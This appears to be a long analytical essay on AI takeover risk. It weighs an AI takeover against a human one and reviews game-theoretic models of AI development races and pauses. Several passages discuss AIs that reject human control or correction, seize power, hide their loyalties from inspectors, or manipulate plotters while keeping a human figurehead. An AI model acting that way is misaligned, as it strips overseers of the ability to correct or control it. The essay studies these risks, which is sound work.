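Even if the average AI is better than the average human, the one that takes over may not be average. The relevant comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a human who has. Seizing power is evidence of bad character in either case, because an AI that does so is one its developers have at least partly failed to align, and a human who does so is probably more ruthless than most.

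The following example uses invented numbers for the chance that each kind of AI or human would seize power if given the opportunity, and for the value of the future under its rule.

| Kind of AI or human | Share of all AIs or humans | Chance of seizing power | Share of those who seize power | Value of its rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with good goals that accepts human control | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 |
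| AI with fairly good goals that rejects human control | 10% | 50% | 33% | 0.6 |
| AI with worthless goals | 20% | 50% | 67% | 0 |
| Decent human | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Selfish human | 15% | 20% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Cruel human | 5% | 40% | 40% | −0.2 |

The average value is 0.69 across all AIs and 0.53 across all humans. Among those who seize power, it falls to 0.20 for AIs and 0.16 for humans. An AI takeover is still slightly better than a human one, and e is 1.05.

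If instead AIs with fairly good goals that reject human control make up only 5% of the total, and AIs with worthless goals 25%, the average AI is still better than the average human, at 0.66 to 0.53. But the average AI that seizes power is worth only 0.10, so a human takeover is better and e falls to 0.93. Whether an AI or a human takeover is better depends on how often an AI that escapes control still has good goals, which is much harder to observe than chatbots' politeness.

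Davidson illustrates the same problem with two bell curves, one for AI values and one for human values. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because nobody knows much about what future AIs will care about. If only those with sufficiently bad values seize power, the AIs that do so could be worse than the humans.

He then argues that a single scale from good to bad values is misleading. An AI might want a good future and still seize power because it does not mind breaking rules to get one. The main safeguard against a takeover is that an AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Developers might teach an AI good goals but fail to make it corrigible, so a takeover is strong evidence that an AI is not corrigible but weaker evidence that its goals are bad. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly separates an AI's view of a takeover's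 result from its view of the acts needed to bring it about. An AI that liked the result might still refuse to lie or kill for it.

How much this helps depends on how hard alignment is. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expects it to get harder as AI training relies more on rewarding results. Davidson asks whether difficulty changes only the chance of a takeover, since his argument is about how bad a takeover would be if it happened. The commenter answers that it changes both, because if alignment is hard, an AI that takes over probably has bad goals as well as no respect for human control.

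Taking over is also weaker evidence of bad character for some human rulers than for others. Davidson considers someone who sets out to seize power for themselves and a few allies. A government that raced because it feared defeat, and won, may have had no such ambition beforehand. In the first version of the example, a rival no worse than the average human would have an R of 0.53, making e only 0.59. A group that stole a powerful AI from a company, by contrast, would have shown that it was able and willing to break the law on a large scale, as a LessWrong commenter points out. So e may depend on how the rival won as well as on who it is.

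### What humans have in common

Davidson's critics argue that human values are much easier to predict than an AI's. Most people like friendship, love, games and pleasure, and even a selfish ruler would probably allow some of these things. AI training, however, has repeatedly produced goals that the trainers did not intend. In a well-known type of failure, a system meant to identify tumours learns to identify the measuring rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs.

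Davidson expects AIs to care about things humans would recognise, because the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn. The ruler example partly supports him, since anyone can understand "find the ruler" as a goal, but a goal can be easy to understand and still be worthless. One critic adds that the goals of more complex systems may become harder to put into human terms, but admits having no strong evidence for this intuition.

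Another argument is that human rulers need other people. Apart from physical needs, most of what people want involves others, whether they want to be loved or feared. So almost no competent person wants humanity to die out.

The reply is that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors had to get along with soldiers, officials and allies. Hitler protected his inner circle while carrying out genocide, but a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might have killed almost everybody. An AI companion could be funnier, more attractive and more loyal than any human one, and a ruler might come to prefer it. A dictator might therefore keep fewer people alive if AI companions were satisfying enough, but the commenters can only guess whether they would be.

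One commenter expects a dictator to make life terrible nearby but to care little about what happens in other galaxies, where people might live well. But many people have strong opinions about how everyone else should live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might collect energy and materials from everywhere within reach.

A human ruler could also change by listening to arguments, feeling remorse or coming to care about their subjects. Davidson suggests that many selfish people treat others badly because it is useful to them, and that a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. One commenter thinks that all but the worst human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, partly because a human's mind is easier to change. In the earlier formula, this would mean a higher r, the chance that the regime ends or reforms. Another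 participant doubts that recovery would be easier, because the ruler could ask a superintelligence how to stay in power, which could lead to the kind of lock-in already described.

The note's title claims only that a human takeover *might* be worse. One commenter complained that people were reading it as a claim about the average case. After reading the arguments, the same commenter still thought a human takeover would probably be better, "with some significant uncertainty", and recalled that earlier discussions among people who study these risks had reached the same conclusion. The arguments make it hard to treat e = 1 as an upper limit, but they are much less successful in showing that e is usually above 1, because Davidson's case depends on an AI keeping good goals after escaping human control, which nobody can yet check.

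### Whether anyone would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think rule by a misaligned AI would be far worse than rule by a human. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its central claim. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that superintelligence will very probably kill everyone if its development continues on its current course. They do not think every possible superintelligence would do this, and they want humanity to build one eventually. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares likewise limits his prediction to systems built with something like today's methods and understanding of AI.

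Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on an early version of Davidson's note, also expects takeover and extinction by default. According to the podcast summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he thinks a superintelligence could pursue its goals better without humans. It could have reason to kill people without hating them, since they use land, energy and materials that it could use for something else, and they might try to switch it off.

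Others who worry about AI takeover think it is unlikely to cause literal extinction. An AI that cared about humans even slightly could keep them alive with a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources. Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and regards the questions their argument depends on as still open.

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people who survived might lose:

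- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives, because they lack food, shelter, friendships or meaningful things to do.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops.

People might suffer one of these without the others. For example, they could live comfortably and fairly freely in a small part of a civilisation they had no say in. Bales doubts that AIs will seek power without limit, and thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. He also explains how disenfranchisement could later lead to extinction. People who want humanity to survive now make many of the important decisions, and an AI takeover would remove that protection.

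A human dictator would also dominate people and might incapacitate them. But humanity would not be disenfranchised, on Bales's definition, as long as one person's whims still shaped civilisation. This difference matters to someone who hopes the dictator will reform, but it would mean little to an ordinary subject, who would have no more influence under a dictator than under an AI.

For people who care mainly about those alive today, e depends heavily on whether an AI takeover would kill them. Suppose they value life under the rival half as much as life after their own side's success. If an AI takeover would certainly kill them, e is 0.5. If they have an even chance of surviving it, with lives worth 0.6 on the same scale, m is 0.3 and e rises to 0.71. If they would certainly survive with such lives, e is 1.25, and they should prefer the AI to the rival.

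### What the AI's own future would be worth

For people who care mainly about the distant future, the survival of a few billion humans matters less than what the AI does with everything else. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs would make good successors to humanity. He uses "aligned" narrowly to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could still want things that humans would be glad for it to have.

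Christiano gives a deliberately unrealistic example. Suppose we simulated the Earth until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation, then showed its members the real world and gave them control of it. They would not be trying to do what we wanted, but they might have friendships, art and moral disagreements of their own. Giving them control might be better than running a substantial risk of extinction. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling here. If we would want another civilisation to be generous to us in this situation, we have some reason to be generous ourselves, particularly towards a civilisation that would do the same for others.

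Christiano does not conclude that every AI would be a good successor. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes him as saying that many people feel "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do", a feeling he does not share. In the discussion of his essay, he says that what an AI wants matters much more than what it experiences, because its preferences determine what it will do with the future. An AI might be conscious and happy and still fill the galaxy with something of no value. In 2018 he thought people had done very little work on which AIs would be good successors, and he called that question his best guess for the most important one in moral philosophy.

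*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people are too sure a future run by an unaligned AI would be worthless, because they tend to imagine the AI as a "paperclip maximiser", a machine that turns everything into paperclips. An AI that learned from human writing might have goals much closer to human ones. Davidson's optimism depends on a similar idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds very unlike ours can matter morally, but still expect an almost worthless future. They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. If it did not value variety, it would use its head start to prevent anyone else, including any aliens it met, from building a different kind of civilisation. Even a mind with complicated goals learned from people might produce nothing of value. Soares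 illustrates this with a story about an AI that covers galaxy after galaxy with complex puppet shows, no two alike, with nothing conscious left to watch them.

A future ruled by a misaligned AI could also be worse than an empty one. Davidson is probably right that an AI would have no desire for revenge, but it could still cause suffering through indifference. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to guide artificial workers, an AI that did not care about suffering might create enormous numbers of minds that suffer. If R is 0.16, as in the example above, lowering m from 0 to −0.5 cuts e from 0.84 to 0.56.

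### When one takeover affects the other

The ranking may seem to justify allowing a human takeover to prevent an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would lose all of it. Suppose also that a human takeover would end the race to build more powerful AI, and so prevent an AI takeover. The future would then be worth 0.9 under a human takeover. If nobody seized power, an AI takeover would still have some chance p of happening later, so the future would be worth 1 − p on average. On these assumptions, anyone who put p above 10% should welcome the human takeover.

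But an attempt at human takeover could make an AI takeover more likely. Most people would oppose the attempt, so the plotters could not ask many people to supervise the AI. They would have to trust it with a great deal of power, train it to hide its real loyalties from inspectors, and carry out plans they might not fully understand. A misaligned AI could encourage them, or offer power to several ambitious people and set them against each other. It could also leave a human leader apparently in charge while the leader was useful, so observers might at first mistake the AI takeover for a human one.

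Some precautions reduce both dangers. Independent inspectors who look for hidden loyalties might find an AI that secretly served its developer's chief executive or itself. Better security would make it harder for a rival to steal an AI or for anyone, including another AI, to tamper with it. A developer can support these measures without deciding whether e is above or below 1.

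## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

Checking an AI system for misalignment takes time, and a developer that stops to check may lose the race. How much checking it will give up depends partly on how much it minds losing, which is measured by enmity (e). Several formal models describe what happens when every competitor makes this trade. In all of them, competition makes a disaster more likely, but their results differ on whether competitors who think extinction is far worse than defeat would be more careful.

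### The original model

Armstrong and colleagues released their model in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. It describes a race between n teams in four steps:

1. Each team receives a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first.
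4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

For example, suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.2. Team B wins by 0.3 to 0.2, although it is less capable, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Team A's higher safety level doesn't reduce that risk, which depends only on the winner's safety level.

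The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution improves a team's score by at most 1. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, doing so will rarely change who wins. If they range from 0 to 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues first consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s in equilibrium, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

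Suppose one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has a benefit and a cost:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The benefit is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

If the benefit were larger than the cost, every team would cut its precautions further. If the cost were larger, every team would add some. The teams therefore settle where se/μ = 1/n, which gives

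s = μ/(en)

or total safety if the formula gives a number above 1. Safety falls as enmity rises and as more teams join. If e is no higher than μ/n, nobody takes any risk.

With two teams and μ = 1, the formula becomes s = 1/(2e). At e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains from this risk, because each still wins half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution. At e = 0.5, both teams choose total safety and there is no risk.

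These percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real risk, which would depend on a value of μ that nobody has measured. If μ were 2 instead of 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 would take no risk either.

### What the teams know about each other

Teams behave differently if each knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team can take precautions and still win, while a weak one can win only by skipping them. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams at e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

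If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the second team accepts defeat if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, which means that a leader with a narrow margin has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

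The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when μ = 1. Armstrong and colleagues consider values of e only up to 1, so the last two rows extend their model beyond their results.

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |

An extension of this kind is valid only if no team would gain by departing from the formula's safety level. If one of two uninformed teams lowers its safety by d, its payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by (0.5 − d), plus a term that does not depend on d. If the team keeps to the formula, the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it cuts its safety by 0.1, it wins 59.5% of the time, but the product falls to 0.238. If it adds 0.1, it wins 40.5% of the time and the product is 0.243. Larger changes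 in either direction do worse. Enmity affects only the term without d, so the result is the same at every e from 0.5 upwards.

For uninformed teams, the risk keeps rising as e passes 1, although a team now regards its rival's success as worse than a disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, the risk stops rising at e = 1 because the second team has already dropped all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always safest, but in the extended model this is no longer true once e exceeds 1.5.

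Enmity (e) also affects the value of a safety agreement. If two uninformed teams both promise total safety and keep the promise, the benefit is greatest at e = 1, where each team gains 0.25. The gain falls to about 0.17 at e = 1.5 and to zero at e = 2. At e = 2, a rival's success is worth −1, so an even chance of victory or defeat averages 0, the same as certain disaster, and neither team has a reason to make the race safer.

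The extended figures may even be too low, because in the model a team can cause a disaster only by winning carelessly. If a real team with e above 1 saw that it was losing, it would want the leader's project to go wrong and might sabotage the leader's precautions.

### How much a small lead matters

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow its lead. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker of two states some chance of winning. How large a chance depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, m. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

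e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the result approaches the original model, in which the higher score always wins.

The effect on safety can be large. The table applies their formula to two states that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with μ and enmity both equal to 1.

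| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% |
| 10 | 88% | 42% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even states that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster may take full precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter more when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and less when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Between equally hostile rivals, a race to scale up a known method would then be more dangerous than a race to discover an unknown one.

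Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Two states that compare capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is safer overall than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues considered only the most decisive kind of race, so their warning about information may not apply when luck plays a larger part.

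Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, because a losing developer may still have a powerful and dangerous system. The larger the loser's influence on overall safety, the riskier the race. Each state then bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions, while some of the benefit depends on what the other state does.

### Falling behind and catching up

Each state in the original model chooses only once, but a real developer can wait, learn more and decide again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time at a partly random rate. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win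 with no risk, so waiting may help, but the rival may act first.

A state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate, or if it is so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail. The race then becomes more dangerous only if that state catches up. If enmity is high and the state has a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can reach the same level of power with less risk. Helping the state that is behind could therefore reduce the danger between bitter enemies and increase it between milder rivals.

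Making a dangerous technology slightly safer can also increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states hold back at first. Between about 17% and 20%, they still avoid that version unless the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage, and the total risk jumps. In a second example, with enmity at 0.6, the states are willing to use more dangerous versions, and the highest total risk is greater.

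Most changes in this model can either raise or lower the risk, but Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never lowers it. They limit enmity (e) to values below 1, arguing that the leaders of two rival states might each prefer domination by the other to mutual annihilation.

### The most reckless competitor

The models so far assume that each side feels the same enmity. In practice, one developer might think a rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction, while another might hardly mind it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) allows for such differences and finds that only the developer most eager to win matters.

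In his model, every developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

A developer whose restrictions are tighter than the loosest developer's lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, because the loosest developer has already set the risk at a higher level. It will therefore loosen its restrictions until they match the others'. If any developer wants to go further, the one with the strongest desire to win will do so first. A careful developer ends up taking the same risks as a reckless one, even if it thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than losing.

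Polborn assigns −1 to a catastrophe, 0 to surviving as a loser and a positive value, g, to winning. On the enmity scale this makes e equal to g/(1 + g), so his developers always have an e below 1. In his numerical example g is 0.1 for the most eager developer, which makes e only about 0.09, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions. He considers two levels of decisiveness. At the lower level, a developer whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's wins about 57% of the time. At the higher level it wins about 95% of the time. His formula gives these risks of catastrophe:

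| Number of developers | Less decisive contest | More decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A developer with no competitors would take no risk. When two developers compete in the more decisive contest, the risk is 42%, although neither would accept more than about a 9% risk of disaster to turn certain defeat into victory. Each has to take much more risk than it thinks victory is worth just to keep an even chance of winning.

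More competitors make the race safer in this example. Being slightly more reckless is less likely to put a developer ahead of nine rivals than of one, and dying is just as bad for the developer however many others die too. Polborn shows that risk is highest with two developers as long as g is at most 1, which corresponds to an e of 0.5. But in the original model, increasing the number of uninformed teams from two to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when e and μ are both 1. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Extra teams then reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Merging rival projects is therefore guaranteed to help only if it leaves a single project.

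The figures in the table are also the best results the developers could hope for. If everyone else has dropped every restriction, a developer gains nothing by keeping its own, so having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium too. Polborn follows earlier work in suggesting that competitors would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium available, but this requires each to trust the others to do the same.

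### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

In the models so far, developers are more careful the worse a disaster is compared with losing, because a worse disaster means a lower e. Tan (December 2025, revised May 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this stops being true near the end of a race. By then, developers in his model have a system that might work, and instead of choosing how safe to make it, they choose whether to deploy it first or come second.

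Tan uses five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works as intended.
- S is the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second.
- π is the probability that the AI is aligned.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side.
- I is what the leader has to invest in order to deploy.

The average payoffs are then:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader gets most of the value if the AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, both sides suffer the whole catastrophe, so (1 − π)D appears in both lines. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

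advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A developer that compares deploying first with coming second should deploy whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. D does not appear in this threshold, so the developer will make the same choice whether a catastrophe would cost a billion dollars or end human life.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to exceed the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). This threshold does depend on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. In this region, after accounting for the risk of catastrophe, a developer expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by letting the rival deploy.

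The following table uses invented numbers: a 90% chance of alignment, an investment of 9, and nothing for whoever comes second.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,121 |

A larger catastrophe raises the survival threshold but does not change the preemption threshold, so the suicide region widens. (Tan's draft subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order in one proposition, but the conclusion holds.) If AGI is worth 50 and D is 100, deploying is worth 26 on average, so the developer would deploy even without a rival. If D is 1,000, deploying is worth −64, but coming second is worth −100, so the developer still deploys. Both sides would then be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth 0 to each.

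A developer in this last position has an enmity (e) of only about 0.04. This means it thinks a catastrophe is about 25 times as bad as the rival's victory, but that belief doesn't affect what it does.

The result becomes more extreme if a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 1,000 and the developer puts its own chance of alignment at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the premium is 100. The developer should then deploy first to stop the rival from deploying, even if AGI is worth nothing. The size of the catastrophe now affects the decision, but it gives the developers most afraid of extinction the most reason to hurry. Both rivals can believe their own AI is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

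Tan also concludes that a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race by itself, because it would only convince people that D is larger. But it might also convince them that alignment is less likely. If that lowered π from 90% to 50% in the example, the preemption threshold would rise from 10 to 18, which would stop some deployments but not one worth 50.

### The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway

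D cancels only because, when one side comes second, its rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan says he assumes by default that the opponent will accelerate, since his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

If the rival might not deploy, D matters again. In the example where AGI is worth 50 and D is 1,000, deploying is worth −64, while waiting is worth −100 if the rival then deploys and 0 if it does not. Deploying is therefore better only if the rival's chance of deploying is above 64%, or above 96% if D is 10,000. The worse the catastrophe, the more certain a developer must be that its rival will deploy for going first to be the better choice. This is why, unlike in Tan's game, a worse catastrophe encourages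 restraint in games where each side can pause if the other does.

The rival's risk may also depend on how much pressure it is under. Tan assumes that alignment becomes more likely the longer developers spend on safety research, but he compares leading and following at a single moment. If holding back gave the rival time for more tests that cut its risk from 10% to 5%, coming second would be worth −50 instead of −100. Waiting would then be better than deploying, even if the rival were certain to deploy.

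*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed rival. Two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to the maximum, and can respond to each other's past choices. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. In this model, higher risk, faster safety progress and greater patience all favour slowing down. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology's maximum speed, so the firms may race even though they could slow down together.

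Tan's result is therefore most convincing for the last days of a race, when a developer has good evidence that its rival is about to deploy and will not be deterred. It is less convincing for the earlier years, when each side's plans still depend on the other's. A developer that wrongly treats its rival as unstoppable may also make this true by giving the rival a reason to think the same of the developer.

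### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region, one of which is to penalize the leader but not the follower. Because the penalty appears only in the leader's payoff, it does not cancel out, and it raises the preemption threshold.

He sets the penalty by asking when someone who cared equally about both sides would deploy. Such a person would count the catastrophe twice, once for each side, and in the example with D at 1,000 would wait until AGI was worth 232. A liability of 2D would give a selfish leader the same threshold. This calculation leaves out everyone outside the race, whom a catastrophe would also kill.

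Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. He accepts that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would be a partial deterrent and would work best against disasters people could survive.

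The sum might not need to be so large. In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the AI is misaligned, but under his proposal the leader would lose the money for certain. With a 10% risk of misalignment, a certain loss of 200 deters as much as a 10% chance of losing 2,000. For human extinction, even a tenth of 2D is far more than anyone could pay, but for a lesser disaster the smaller sum could make the scheme affordable. The scheme would still need an authority able to hold a powerful state's money and refuse to give it back.

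The other remedy is to give whoever comes second a share of the prize, S. If S is one half, the leader gains nothing by being first, and the preemption threshold becomes infinite. In the example with D at 1,000, a share of about 48% is enough to raise the threshold to 232. The share has to be larger when the catastrophe is worse, but it never has to exceed half. Tan bases this remedy on a *windfall clause*, a commitment to distribute the profits from advanced AI, and would write it into a treaty.

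Because prize-sharing lowers enmity (e), it should help in the other models too, where lower enmity means equal or lower risk. Prize-sharing could also make monitoring safer. Tan expects that reliable monitoring would make a race less intense while both sides were far from AGI, because each could see that the other was not about to deploy. Close to the end, a developer that saw through the same monitoring that it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once. It would have less reason to do so if it were guaranteed a share of the prize.

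The promise is hard to rely on because the winner would have enough power to break it. If each side thought the other had only a 50% chance of keeping it, a promised share of 48% would be worth only 24% in expectation. The preemption threshold in the example would then be about 19, not much above the threshold of 10 with no promise.

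## Games in which each side races or pauses

The models so far start with a race already under way. In another group of games, two states choose between racing and pausing, so a race can be avoided. A mutual pause can last on trust alone if that choice is a trust dilemma, but it needs enforcement if the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a disaster and fear of a rival's victory have different effects in these games, and both effects can be calculated.

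### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, without defending, the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival, since a state that did neither would have no reason to race. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to bring three dangers.

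The most immediate risk of racing is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that a limited strike would not lead to all-out war. A racing state could avoid this if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but one that large would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be very close, with no time to spare for safety. To keep its lead, the leader would have to stop the rival from stealing its work, which would give the rival more reason to attack.

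The winner might also lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they think the first assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its own country's army. The very rapid progress that such an advantage requires would leave little time to work out how to control each new system.

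Even a controlled superintelligence could help someone take over the country that built it. A race makes this more likely, since the project would have to be fast and secret. Soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, but the public would have no say in which orders the system should refuse.

All three dangers give a state reason not to build superintelligence if its rival is not building it. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought slavery under the Nazis was better than a chance of ending humanity, but their argument does not require any state to agree with him. The game is a trust dilemma because even a state that cares only about its own survival would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

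The payoff table they print does not quite show this. It gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. When one side cooperates and the other races, the printed payoffs are 2 and 0. By the usual convention the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row, which would give 2 to the side that cooperates alone and 0 to the side that races alone. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other side did, and neither side would need to trust the other. Swapping the two numbers produces the game that the text describes:

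| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side cooperates | Payoff if the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that the other side will. But in Katzke and Futerman's earlier example, with a 10% risk of disaster and an enmity of 1, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will not build. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, but a treaty is far easier to design if a state needs to be only 11% confident, rather than 90%, that the other side will cooperate.

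Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a technology is easy to tell apart from related civilian technology and is not yet widely used in the economy and the military. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could spot, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman grant that this could change if developers learned to train such systems on far fewer chips or across many small sites.

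### When a mutual pause can hold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, replaces invented payoffs with a formula. It responds to two people who think a pause is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the temptation to break a treaty and race to superintelligence would be too strong. Hunter Ash, writing on social media, argued that nuclear deterrence works only because a state can build weapons without firing them. He thinks building and firing are the same act with AGI, so a side that doesn't build it has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

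The post defines four quantities. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth L and a disaster is worth D to both sides, where L and D are negative. (This W is the whole payoff from winning and not the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model.) The chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it is q, which people in the field often call P(doom). If both sides race, each is equally likely to finish first. A side's average payoffs are then:

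- both pause: 0
- it races alone: (1 − q)W + qD
- it pauses alone: (1 − q)L + qD
- both race: (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

If the other side is going to pause, racing is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W + qD is more than 0. A mutual pause is therefore a Nash equilibrium once

q > W/(W − D)

The crossover is at q = 50%, Ash's figure, if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if a disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A mutual race is an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because a side that pauses while its rival races gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. The game is therefore a trust dilemma when the risk is above the crossover. It is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below the crossover, on the post's assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good.

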